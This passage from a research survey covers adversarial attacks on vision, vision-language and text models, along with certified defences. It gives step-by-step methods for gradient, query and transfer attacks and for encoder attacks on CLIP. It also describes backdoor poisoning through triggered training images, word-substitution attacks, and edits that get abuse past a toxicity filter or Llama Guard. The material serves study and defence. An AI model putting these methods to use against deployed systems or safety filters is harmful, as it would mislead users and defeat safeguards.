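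Their own experiments show how large the remaining gap is. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network classified 93.8% of clean images correctly and none of the attacked ones. The most robust network in their main comparison scored 84.5% on clean images and 48.6% on attacked ones, although it had reached about 91% on attacked training images. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, raised the scores to 84.7% and 52.3%. The attack took only ten steps, so the robust networks' scores on attacked images are probably too high. On MNIST, robustness did not lower accuracy on clean images. One robust network classified 99.59% of clean digits correctly, compared with 99.51% for the ordinary network, and 98.73% of attacked ones.

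Neither side has refuted the other. Tsipras and colleagues proved that the conflict between accuracy and robustness is unavoidable for some data, and Yang and colleagues gave good reasons to think that standard image collections are not data of that kind. Whatever the cause, these methods of training for robustness still reduce accuracy on photographs.

### Predictive features that people do not use

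Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that the weak clues in such examples have counterparts in real images. They call these counterparts non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the correct label but that people don't notice and a small change can reverse. In their view, a network that relies on these patterns has learned something true about the data, and the attacker exploits it.

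Their best-known experiment trains a network on images whose labels all look wrong:

1. Take a picture of a dog and alter it slightly until an existing classifier labels it a cat.
2. Store the altered picture with the label "cat", although a person still sees a dog.
3. Do the same for the whole training set, with various pairs of classes, and train a new network on the result.
4. Test the new network on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

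The new network classified ordinary test images far better than chance, which suggests that the small changes carried useful information about real cats and were not meaningless quirks of the first classifier. In a stricter version of the experiment, all pictures of one class received the same wrong label, so a network that relied on the visible animal would have misclassified the test images. Accuracy was lower but still well above chance.

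This is strong evidence that the changes carry information about the target class. It also helps explain why an attack on one network transfers to another, since networks trained on similar data tend to learn the same patterns.

Non-robust features may not fully explain why small changes mislead networks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are real features, since researchers extract them from networks trained on labelled images. They may be useful mainly to other networks trained in the same way. Salvatore and colleagues object that robust networks do more than ignore certain patterns, because they also assign a much narrower set of images to each class.

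### How much of image space a class fills

For each class, Salvatore and colleagues directly measured the set of all possible inputs, including ones that look like static, that a network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold. To sample it, they started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the network's confidence passed the threshold.

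They then estimate how many dimensions the samples occupy. One of their two measures, the participation ratio, uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along perpendicular directions:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

This measure of dimension is 4 for four equal variances and about 1.2 for variances of 9, 1, 0 and 0. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. For a standard ImageNet network, which takes larger images, it was over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20. Results were similar for CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, and the dimension was as high for a meaningless string of letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

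Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, which explains the phrase "exponential misalignment" in the title. If the set for "cat" nearly fills the space of possible images, every dog picture must be close to some point in that set.

If the account is right, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional sets, and random images should lie further from those sets. Both predictions held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness. The most robust networks still had sets of about 250 dimensions. Samples from most sets looked like noise, but a few from the lowest-dimensional sets, with roughly 80 to 140 dimensions, were recognisable as a horse, a dog or a deer.

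The correlation is clear, but it does not show that dimension causes the vulnerability. The sampling method also ties the two predictions together. If a network is easy to fool, the search stops close to its random starting point, so the samples look like random noise and have a high measured dimension for that reason alone. Salvatore and colleagues checked that distances measured from real photographs follow the same pattern, which addresses this problem for the distance measure but not for the dimension measure.

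On their account, robustness probably requires human-like categories. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested whether robust networks have such categories. They took four highly robust ImageNet classifiers and generated 1,008 images on which two of them confidently disagreed, with one labeling an image a lion, for example, and the other a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each image.

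On images designed to make two networks disagree, each of the four networks matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The majority vote of the other participants matched those choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Exactly one of the two networks agrees with a given person on each image, so the average over the four networks has to be about 50%. However, none of the four did better than its rivals, although a network with human-like categories could have scored about 86%.

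The results for 17 other robust networks avoid this problem because those networks played no part in making the images. Participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The networks agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, and the more robust ones did not agree with them more often.

The two papers are compatible, because full robustness could require human-like categories even if the partial robustness of current networks doesn't produce them. Reznik and colleagues also used images that differ from real photographs by more than the small changes these networks learned to withstand. Still, their result counts against the hope that raising robustness scores will also produce human-like vision.

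### What a certificate guarantees

Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated budget, including untested ones, alters the output. The worst-case calculation for the linear classifier above provides such a guarantee. If the score is more than 0.96 away from the switching point, no change of up to 8/255 per input can flip the label.

The same idea works for any network whose scores change slowly. Yang and colleagues show that if no class score changes by more than 1/r per unit of distance and the correct class leads by at least 2, no input change of size r or less can alter the label. For a large network, it is hard to prove a limit on how fast the scores change that is tight enough to be useful.

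Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter avoided this difficulty in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Their method treats the network as a sealed box and surrounds it with noise:

1. Make many copies of the input and add independent bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to every value.
2. Let the network label each copy.
3. Output the most common label.
4. Use the counts to calculate a cautious lower limit for the top label's true share, p_A, and an upper limit for the runner-up's share, p_B. If the two are too close, give no answer.

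The output then cannot change for any perturbation whose L2 size is below

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, this gives 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or a radius of about 0.64.

The guarantee holds because shifting the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the vote shares cannot change much. In the worst case, the network's boundary is flat and perpendicular to the shift. A shift of size s then reduces the top share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − s/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. At s = 0.64, the top share in the example has fallen from 90% to 50%, and the runner-up's share has risen to 50%.

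The certificate guarantees that the label stays the same, even if that label is wrong. The network must also recognise images under heavy noise, and this requirement usually lowers its accuracy. Because the method estimates the shares from samples, there is a small chance that the certificate is false. Certifying a larger radius takes many more samples. If all of 1,000 noisy copies receive the same label, the method can certify a radius of about 1.23 at 99.9% confidence. With 100,000 unanimous copies, the radius is only about 1.91.

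The choice of norm matters even more. On an image with 3,072 inputs, changing each one by 8/255 produces a perturbation of L2 size 1.74, far beyond the certified radius of 0.64. That radius covers a change of just under 3/255 at every input. On an image with 150,528 inputs, it covers a change of less than 0.5/255 at every input.

### Word substitutions and robot trajectories

Most of these results do not apply directly to text, because the theorems on spheres, data and accuracy assume that inputs can change by tiny amounts. Salvatore and colleagues only speculate that language models have a similar problem, in which vast numbers of gibberish sequences would each make a model confidently predict a given next word.

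The proof by Yang and colleagues is an exception because it works with any reasonable measure of distance, including the number of replaced words. But its assumption fails under that measure, because "the film is good" and "the film is bad" are one word apart. If only synonyms count as allowed changes, the two sentences are no longer neighbours and the proof may apply again.

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) adapts smoothing to text by replacing the added noise with random word substitutions and taking a vote over the resulting sentences. If two words have similar lists of possible replacements, swapping one for the other barely affects the random sentences. Suppose that each swap leaves 80% of a word's list the same. One swap can then change a label's share of the vote by at most 20 percentage points, two by at most 36 and three by at most 49. A label that leads by 90% to 10% is guaranteed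 to stay ahead after any two swaps, because the shares can move no closer than 54% to 46%, but this is not guaranteed after three. The guarantee covers only swaps on the lists, not rewriting the sentence or adding a new one.

Smoothing can certify a single decision by a control policy in much the same way as it certifies a classifier's label. Suppose the policy picks from a short list of actions, the environment is deterministic, and a certificate holds at every step of an undisturbed run. Then an attacker who alters only the observations, and stays within the budget, cannot change the run. The first action stays the same, so it leads to the same next state, and this repeats at every later step.

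A robot arm makes continuous movements, so a small change in what it sees can slightly change how it moves. The camera then records a view that did not occur in the undisturbed run, and the certificates from that run no longer apply. A bound on the total error has to allow for growth at every step. Over 220 steps, the length of a short task in the simulated robot tests described earlier, errors growing by 1% per step would become about nine times as large, and errors growing by 5% per step about 46,000 times as large. Feedback may well shrink the errors in practice, but a guarantee needs proof that it always does, even when a gripper touches an object and a tiny difference decides whether it holds or slips.

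In *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Kumar, Levine and Feizi added noise to every observation and certified the reward of the whole episode instead of each action. Their proof holds even if the attacker adapts each change to everything that has happened so far. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, a robot that completes its task in 90% of noisy runs would still succeed at least half the time against any attack with a total L2 size of up to 0.64.

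That total has to cover the entire run. Spread over 220 images of 3,072 inputs each, it allows a change of about a fifth of one brightness step per input, which is too small for an 8-bit camera image to record. By comparison, a patch covering 2% of a single 224 × 224 colour image could have an L2 size of about 27. Each noisy sample is a complete run of the task, so collecting thousands of them is practical in a simulator but slow and expensive on a real arm. A certificate from a simulator applies to the real robot only as far as the simulator is accurate. The guarantee covers only changes to what the robot observes, so it does not protect against an attacker who moves the objects themselves.

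## Experiments on digital images

In a digital experiment, researchers edit the pixel values that a network receives. No camera comes between the edit and the network, so the perturbation arrives exactly as the attack computed it. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) reports that most published attacks on vision systems work this way. Many of the best-known results date from before 2018 and concern networks with no defence, so they provide little evidence about failure rates in current systems.

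### Following the gradient

The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes the gradient of the loss at the original image, written ∇ₓL, keeps only its sign at each pixel, and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

Suppose three pixels have brightness levels of 100, 150 and 200, the gradient at them is 0.03, −0.002 and 0.4, and ε is 8 levels. The attack changes them to 108, 142 and 208. The second pixel changes as much as the third, although it has 200 times less effect on the loss. An L-infinity limit applies to each pixel separately, so changing the second pixel does not reduce how much the attack can change the others.

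To obtain a chosen label t, the attacker moves in the direction that lowers the loss for t:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), t))

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) points out that the method needs only one gradient calculation per image. This makes it suitable for producing the many attacked images that adversarial training requires.

In an early experiment, Goodfellow and colleagues fooled an undefended digit classifier, which gave its wrong answers with an average confidence of 97.6%. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) recounts that on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the network's first choice was wrong for about 63% to 69% of attacked images, with perturbation limits from 2 to 32 brightness levels. Making the limit 16 times as large changed the error rate by only about six percentage points, probably because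 the gradient at the original image poorly predicts the loss 32 levels away.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Calculate the gradient at that point and move every pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, bring it back to the limit. Do the same for any value outside the valid range of brightness.
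4. Repeat from step 2.

In symbols, with Π for the correction in step 3:

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₖ), y)))

With α = 2, and starting from the original values for simplicity, the first step moves the same three pixels to 102, 148 and 202. If the gradient at the second pixel then becomes positive, the next step returns that pixel to 150 and moves the others to 104 and 204. The one-step attack would have moved the second pixel to 142, using a gradient that soon reversed. If the third pixel keeps rising, it reaches 208 after four steps. A fifth step would take it to 210, and the correction brings it back to 208.

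Kurakin and colleagues had already used the repeated step. Madry and colleagues added evidence of the attack's strength by running it from many random starting points. The runs ended at similar peaks of the loss, as *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023) recounts. Madry and colleagues argued that no attack relying only on gradients would do better. This is good evidence but not a proof, since the runs could all have missed a higher, narrower peak.

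Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026), in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, compared both attacks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.06, or about 15 brightness levels. ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, labelled 95.0% of clean images correctly. The one-step attack reduced this to 18.7% and PGD reduced it to zero. ViT-L/16 is a larger network that cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. Its accuracy fell from 98.1% to 22.7% under the one-step attack and 12.1% under PGD. AutoAttack, a slower combination of several attacks, reduced it to 8.7% while distorting the images less, which shows that PGD had not found the worst case for that network.

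### Searching for the smallest change

The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen label. Szegedy and colleagues had posed the same problem in 2013, when they made a network called AlexNet label a dog an ostrich. Carlini and Wagner minimise a sum of two terms:

‖δ‖ + c · g(x + δ)

The first term is the size of the perturbation. The function g is positive while the attack is failing and at most zero once the network gives the target label. For example, g can be the amount by which the target's score falls below the highest other score, or zero if the target's score is the highest. The constant c sets the weight given to success relative to size.

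Suppose a perturbation of size 3 leaves the target label 4 points behind, while one of size 5 puts it ahead. The attacker looks for the perturbation that minimizes its size plus c times the target label's shortfall. With c = 1, this sum is 3 + 4 = 7 for the failed attempt and 5 for the successful one, so the successful one is chosen. With c = 0.1, the sums are 3.4 and 5, so the smaller perturbation is chosen even though it fails. The attacker therefore tries several values of c, uses gradient descent to lower the sum for each, and keeps the smallest perturbation that worked.

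This takes more computation than PGD, but it estimates each image's distance to the target label. A researcher can use those distances to work out the success rate for any budget.

Carlini and Wagner developed the attack while testing defensive distillation, a training method that seemed to protect networks. An early version of their work, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), explains why older attacks had failed. Distillation makes the network's internal scores very large before they are converted to probabilities. With two classes, a lead of 2 points gives a probability of about 88%, but a lead of 40 gives one so close to 100% that a computer may round it to 100%. The gradient then vanishes, so an attack that follows it has no direction in which to change the image. When Carlini and Wagner modified a standard attack by scaling the scores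 down and making two other small changes, it produced the chosen wrong label for 96.4% of MNIST digits. It altered 4.7% of the pixels on average, or about 37 of 784.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) then presented versions of the new attack for the L0, L2 and L-infinity norms, which also defeated the defence. Adversarial examples had existed despite the defence, but earlier searches had missed them.

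### Changing a single pixel

Su and colleagues showed in 2017 that one pixel can be enough. The attacker chooses a position and a colour, and the budget is an L0 norm of 1 with no limit on how far the colour may change. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels and each can take about 16.8 million colours, which makes roughly 17 billion possible attacks. Su and colleagues searched them with differential evolution, a method that needs no gradient:

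1. Create a set of candidates, each a position and a colour.
2. Combine existing candidates to make new ones.
3. Ask the network to classify the image with each new candidate applied.
4. Keep the candidates that bring the network closest to a mistake, and repeat.

*A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attack succeeded on up to 68% of CIFAR-10 images and less often on other datasets. Akhtar and colleagues note that it generally works better on images of 64 × 64 pixels or smaller. One pixel is about 0.1% of a CIFAR-10 image but only 0.002% of a 224 × 224 photograph.

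The result counts against the idea that adversarial examples come only from many small changes adding up. In the linear classifier described earlier, with weights of ±0.01, changing all three colour values of one pixel could move the score by at most 0.03. If one pixel can change the label, the network must respond to some pixels far more strongly than to others.

The 68% figure is not a reliable estimate for modern vision systems. Most of the 32 studies that Morshed and colleagues reviewed used small or narrow sets of images, and almost none measured the attack on vision transformers or on the encoders inside multimodal models. The reviewers rightly draw no conclusion about whether these systems are safer. Their search may also have missed relevant work. They report removing 3,647 duplicates from 3,929 records, but 3,113 of those records came from Google Scholar alone, so at least 2,831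 Google Scholar records would have to be duplicates for the count to be right.

### One perturbation for many images

The attacks above compute a new perturbation for each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues instead looked for a single universal perturbation that would change a network's classification of most images. Their method goes through a set of training images one at a time. If the current perturbation already changes an image's label, the method skips that image. Otherwise it finds a small extra change that pushes the image across the nearest class boundary, adds this change to the perturbation, and shrinks the total if it exceeds the size limit.

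Akhtar and colleagues recount that a perturbation of about 4% of the image's norm changed the labels that popular ImageNet networks gave to around 80% of images. A change of that size was often barely visible. With only 2,000 training images, the method still changed the labels of about 50%. Both percentages count every image whose label changed, including those the network had labelled wrongly to begin with.

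A universal perturbation matters in practice because the attacker can prepare it before seeing the image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also found that these perturbations often worked on networks other than the one used to compute them.

### Attacking without the parameters

A transfer attack needs a substitute network. This may be a public network for the same task or one that the attacker trains on the target's outputs.

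A perturbation tuned too closely to the substitute relies on quirks that the target doesn't share, much like overfitting in ordinary training. To reduce this problem, some researchers add momentum to the repeated gradient step, which carries part of each earlier step into the next. Others randomly resize and pad the image at each step, which favors perturbations that still work after these changes.

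Akhtar and colleagues give typical results for ImageNet networks. Average success on other networks ranged from 78% to 88% in one set of untargeted attacks and from 32% to 43% in a set of targeted attacks. They note that targeted perturbations are often visible. Lower success is expected for targeted attacks, because they must produce one particular label out of hundreds of wrong ones. Akhtar and colleagues don't give the limits on perturbation size, so the two sets may also have differed in how much they changed the images.

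Alternatively, the attacker can query the target itself. If the target returns a score for each label, the attacker can estimate the gradient by slightly raising and then lowering one input value at a time and comparing the scores. Doing this for every value takes 6,144 queries for one gradient on a CIFAR-10 image and 301,056 on a 224 × 224 colour photograph. Much of the research on query attacks is about reducing that number, for example by searching only among smooth patterns or by reusing information from earlier queries.

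Some systems return only a label. The attacker can still proceed as follows:

1. Start with an image that the system already labels wrongly, such as a picture of something else.
2. Blend it towards the original image until the label is about to change back.
3. Query points near that boundary to estimate which way it faces.
4. Move along the boundary to a point closer to the original, and repeat.

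Rahmati and colleagues exploited the fact that the decision boundary is often nearly flat close to an image, so an attacker can find its direction with fairly few queries. Akhtar and colleagues show an example in which this attack used 10,000 queries to make a model label an image of a mousetrap as a birdhouse. Another team's attack on a face recognition system took 6,147 queries. One attack on MNIST digits needed as few as 12, which further suggests that digits are an easy test.

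An attacker who makes more queries can usually succeed with a smaller perturbation. But those queries leave thousands of nearly identical images in the operator's records, whereas an attacker using a transfer attack can submit just one image.

### Missed objects, wrong regions and swapped identities

In most of these experiments, the network gives one label to a whole image. Attacks on networks that perform other tasks use the same gradient methods with a different loss, and they cause different kinds of failure.

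An object detector draws boxes around objects and gives each box a label and a confidence. It discards boxes with low confidence, so an attacker can hide a pedestrian by lowering the confidence of every box that covers the pedestrian. If even one of those boxes keeps a high confidence, the detector still finds the person, which may be partly why Akhtar and colleagues describe detectors as relatively hard to fool. Even so, Xu, Lu and Wang (2025), in *A Survey of Adversarial Examples in Computer Vision*, report that Xie and colleagues deceived several different systems with perturbations optimised against both detection and segmentation.

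In segmentation, an attacker can try to make the network mislabel the whole image or only part of it, for instance by having a pedestrian's pixels labelled as road. The usual accuracy figure can stay high when only part of the image is mislabelled. If the pedestrian covers 1% of the image and everything else is correct, the network still scores 99%.

Object trackers follow objects across video frames. Many predict where each object will be in the next frame and then match the prediction to the nearest detection. Suppose two cars drive side by side and an attacker shifts the detected box of car A towards car B for a few frames. The tracker then estimates that A is moving towards B. When the attack stops, the tracker may assign A's identity to B and treat the real car A as a new object.

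Li and colleagues report that Tracker Hijacking (Jia and colleagues, 2020) used sparse changes of this sort to cause long-lasting failures. Counting only the frames in which the detector made a mistake would therefore understate the harm. In another attack, a pattern inserted in the first frame made a single-object tracker lose its target in later frames.

### Why shared encoders matter

Lu and colleagues aimed a single perturbation at the internal features of a substitute network, without targeting any particular task, and found that it could disrupt classification, detection and segmentation. Attacks on encoders extend this idea, because many current systems use the same encoder.

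CLIP is the most important example. Its developers trained it on 400 million pairs of images and captions to produce similar lists of numbers for matching images and texts. Other developers then used its image encoder to process images in their own systems. LLaVA-1.5, an open model that answers questions about images, passes the output of a CLIP encoder through a simple connecting layer to a language model.

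An attacker can search for a small change δ to an image x that moves the encoder's output E(x + δ) far from E(x), or close to E(z) for a chosen image z. The attacker doesn't need labels, the user's question or access to the language model. If the encoder gives a photograph of a dog almost the same representation as one of a stop sign, every system that relies on that encoder will use the wrong representation of the photograph.

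Li and colleagues argue that compromising a shared image encoder affects all the systems and robots built on it. They give the example of AnyAttack (2025), a white-box attack on CLIP's image encoder that used LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned images. The argument is strongest for systems that keep the encoder's parameters unchanged. Llama 3.2 Vision, an open model from Meta, has a different and larger image encoder, so an attack on CLIP would affect it only if the attack transferred.

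### Tests of vision-language models

Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, attacked LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision using untargeted PGD with full access to the models. They used 500 images with questions from the standard VQA v2 dataset and altered only the images. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, LLaVA's accuracy fell from 87.4% to 79.0% and Llama's from 42.8% to 33.0%.

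The attack was probably weak, which may be why these drops are small compared with the results for classifiers. With a budget of 255/255, an attacker can replace the image with any other image, including a blank one, yet LLaVA scored 51.4%. Llama's accuracy rose from 32.4% with a budget of 4/255 to 37.4% with 128/255. The larger budget allows every change that the smaller one does, so accuracy could not have risen if the search had found the worst case.

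The scoring was also lenient. An answer counted as correct if it contained any of the human answers or was contained in one, so "no" would match "snow". Some answers can be guessed without the image, which may also have kept the scores up.

Fox and colleagues suggest that Llama was the more robust model, mainly because its accuracy fell less under large perturbations. At 8/255, however, Llama lost 23% of its correct answers, while LLaVA lost 10%. Meta reports an accuracy of 75.2% for Llama on the full collection, and Fox and colleagues attribute most of the difference between that figure and their own to their set-up. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about which model is harder to attack.

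Earlier experiments that they describe found much larger effects. Schlarmann and Hein (2023) could fully control the captions written by OpenFlamingo, another open model, with changes of only 1/255. Bailey and colleagues (2023) optimised images to make a version of LLaVA produce text of their choice, and succeeded more than 80% of the time with budgets between 1/255 and 64/255. In Meta's own tests of Llama Guard 3 Vision, which screens conversations for harmful content, a PGD attack with a budget of 8/255 raised the share of harmful material that the model misjudged from 21% to 70%.

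Bhagwatkar and colleagues (2024) found that neither a larger language model nor higher image resolution made the systems they tested more robust.

### Backdoors

In the simplest way of planting a backdoor, the attacker tampers with the training images:

1. Choose a trigger, such as a small yellow square, and a target label.
2. Add the trigger to some of the training images.
3. Give those images the target label and put them back in the training set.

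Suppose the attacker puts the square on 100 pictures of stop signs and labels them "speed limit". These labels conflict with the shape of the sign, so the network can fit all its training data only by learning that the square overrides the shape. It still recognises ordinary stop signs, so a test on clean images does not reveal the attack.

BadNets, a 2017 project by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, demonstrated this with handwritten digits and traffic signs. In the traffic sign experiment, a small sticker made the network misread a stop sign. BadEncoder, by Jia, Liu and Gong, applied the attack to pretrained image encoders. Classifiers that other people built on a tampered encoder inherited the backdoor, even when their own training data was clean.

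Someone who inspects the training images can detect the attack if the trigger is visible. Akhtar and colleagues describe later work that disguises the trigger as a natural-looking reflection or varies it from image to image. Another method flips selected bits of the network's parameters in a computer's memory, without tampering with the training data.

A universal perturbation may look similar to a backdoor trigger, because each is a single pattern that works on many images. But the designer of a universal perturbation has to search for a weakness left by ordinary training, while a backdoor attacker creates the weakness and chooses what triggers it. The backdoor attacker needs access to the data, the training process or the stored parameters, but may need very little control over later inputs. Making a network more resistant to small pixel changes would not necessarily remove a backdoor,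 since the trigger can be a large and obvious object.

### Getting the altered pixels to the network

A digital attack can prove that a harmful input exists, but whether anyone could deliver it depends on how images reach the system.

A person who uploads an image to an online service controls every pixel, but the service may compress the image before the network processes it. Evans and colleagues tested the effect of JPEG compression on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The one-step attack cut ResNet-18's accuracy from 79.3% to 23.4%. Compressing the attacked images removed part of the perturbation and raised accuracy to 45.9%. The attacker did not try to allow for compression.

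When Evans and colleagues compressed the images before attacking them, accuracy fell to 8.5%. It is unclear how much the compression helped the attacker, because the paper gives accuracy under the ordinary one-step attack as both 23.4% and 10.0% for the same network, images and stated budget.

Li and colleagues describe an attack called HitM, which intercepts a robot's camera data before the operating system processes it. This lets an attacker alter the images without having a file to edit. An attacker with that much access may have simpler ways to make the robot fail.

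## Experiments on written text

Gradient attacks on images rely on tiny pixel changes, which have no equivalent in text. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) point out that readers can see every edit to a sentence, and that replacing one word can drastically alter its meaning.

Gradients are also harder to use on text. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and an attacker with white-box access can calculate which small shift in those numbers would raise the loss. But the shifted numbers usually match no word, as Zhang and colleagues note in their survey of attacks on text. For example, if the network stores "good" as (0.8, 0.1) and the attack shifts it to (0.82, 0.07), the nearest real word may still be "good", in which case the text stays the same. A bigger shift may reach another word, but that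 word may not fit the grammar or may mean the opposite.

Attackers therefore choose among whole edits to characters, words or sentences. Most of the best-known experiments date from 2017 to 2020 and used networks that are now long out of date, so their success rates are history and not estimates for current systems. Huq and Pervin (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts*, and Goyal and colleagues describe attacks on four main tasks:

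- In sentiment analysis, a network decides whether a review is positive or negative, and the attack makes it choose wrongly.
- In inference, a network decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. The attack may make it see a contradiction where the second sentence follows.
- In question answering, a network finds the answer in a paragraph, and the attack makes it pick a false one.
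- In translation, the attack garbles the output, removes a chosen word from it or inserts one.

### Changing characters

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found a way to use the gradient without producing impossible text. Their classifier stores each character as a list with one entry per symbol in the alphabet, which is 1 for the character present and 0 for all others. The gradient gives a number for every entry, including the zeros, so the attacker can estimate the effect of replacing character a with character b:

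estimated rise in loss = ∂L/∂x_b − ∂L/∂x_a

If the text has a "d" at some position, and the gradient there is 0.1 for "d", 0.7 for "P" and 0.3 for "t", switching to "P" should raise the loss by about 0.6 and switching to "t" by about 0.2. One gradient calculation ranks every possible swap in the text, whereas testing each swap separately would take 13,800 queries for a 200-character text with an alphabet of 70 symbols. The attack recalculates the gradient after each swap and follows several promising sequences of edits at once.

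Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a network that sorted news stories into four topics and had an error rate of 8.3%. When the attack could change up to 10% of the characters, it succeeded 98.2% of the time. In one story, about Soweto's centenary, replacing the last letter of "mood" with a capital P made the network change its classification from world news to science and technology. The changes affected people much less, with a median accuracy of 87.5% on the original stories and 85.7% on the altered ones.

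The network was so sensitive because it builds its representation of a word from the letters, so one wrong letter can move that representation close to that of an unrelated word. When "local" became "loral", the nearest words included "moral" and "coral".

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, damaged translations without searching for the most harmful changes to the text. They swapped two neighbouring letters inside every word of at least four letters, then had the Nematus system translate the text from German into English. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 34.2 to 3.4. When about 40% of the words contained misspellings that people had made, the score was 10.7. Belinkov and Bisk also report substantial drops with small amounts of noise. An attacker who only wants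 to ruin a translation would therefore need little skill, though producing a particular wrong translation is probably harder.

Simple edits can also get abuse past a filter. Goyal and colleagues report that Perspective, a Google tool for rating toxic comments, gave lower toxicity scores when researchers added full stops and spaces. An abuser does not mind odd-looking text as long as the victim can read it.

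### Replacing words

TextFooler, the rewording program by Jin and colleagues, needs only the classifier's labels and confidence scores:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how much this changes the classifier's output. Rank the words by the size of the effect, leaving out common words such as "the".
2. For the top word, list up to 50 words with similar embeddings. Keep those that are the same part of speech and that leave the whole sentence similar enough, according to a separate network.
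3. Try each remaining word. If any of them changes the label, use the one that keeps the sentence most similar, and stop.
4. Otherwise keep the substitute that lowers the confidence most, and go on to the next word in the ranking.

Suppose a classifier is 95% confident that a 20-word review is positive. Deleting "moving" lowers the confidence to 60%, deleting "clever" instead lowers it to 80%, and deleting any other word barely changes it. The attack tries ten substitutes for "moving". None changes the label, but "touching" lowers the confidence to 65%, so the attack keeps that substitution. It then tries ten substitutes for "clever", and "ingenious" lowers the confidence to 45%, which changes the label. The search took 41 queries: one for the original, 20 for the deletions and 20 for the substitutes.

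In the worst case, the attack tries ten substitutes for each of the 20 words, which takes about 220 queries, compared with 7 × 10²⁰ possible versions of the text. On real film reviews averaging 20 words, TextFooler needed an average of 166 queries.

A greedy search like this never reconsiders a word, so it can miss combinations that work. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) compared a greedy search with a genetic search under the same rules for substitutes. The greedy search succeeded on 91.1% of short film reviews with an average of 77 queries, while the genetic search succeeded on 95.0% but needed about 3,200 queries.

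The genetic search by Alzantot and colleagues starts with 60 altered versions of a text, favours those closest to fooling the network, and combines pairs by taking each word at random from one or the other. It then replaces one more word in each new version and repeats. The researchers tested it on a network that classified 90% of long film reviews correctly. Of the reviews the network had got right, the attack changed the label of 97%, replacing 14.7% of the words on average. One successful edit changed "terrible" to "horrific" and "kids" to "youngsters". On an inference network with 83% accuracy, the attack succeeded less often, 70% of the time, probably because the sentences it could edit had only nine words on average.

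TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% on short film reviews, changing about one word in six, and from 89.4% to 4.0% on natural language inference. Much of the drop depended on the ranking step, which selects the words to replace. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words in the reviews but chose them at random, BERT still scored 68.3%.

Two of their other results suggest limits on what an attacker could do in practice. When long film reviews were altered to fool one network, other networks still classified 75% to 90% of them correctly. In a test on fake news, the program easily made a detector call a real article fake, but it was much harder to make the detector call a fake article real, which is what someone spreading false stories would want.

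### Adding a sentence

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, left the original paragraph intact and added a sentence that resembles the question without answering it:

1. Change important words in the question, so that "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" asks about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. Pick a false answer of the same grammatical type as the true one, such as "Central Park".
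3. Combine the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have five people correct the grammar independently, and have three others reject any version that is ungrammatical or conflicts with the true answer.

The attack then tries the approved versions and uses the one that produces the worst answer. Jia and Liang scored answers by F1, which measures the word overlap between the given answer and the true one. The attack lowered the average F1 of 16 published systems from 75.4 to 36.4.

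People's scores also fell under this attack, from 92.6 to 79.5, but several groups answered each question and only the worst result counted, so ordinary slips lowered the score. In a fairer version, Jia and Liang added one approved sentence, chosen at random without querying the system. People then scored 89.2, a drop of 3.4 points, while the 16 systems averaged about 47, a drop of nearly 29.

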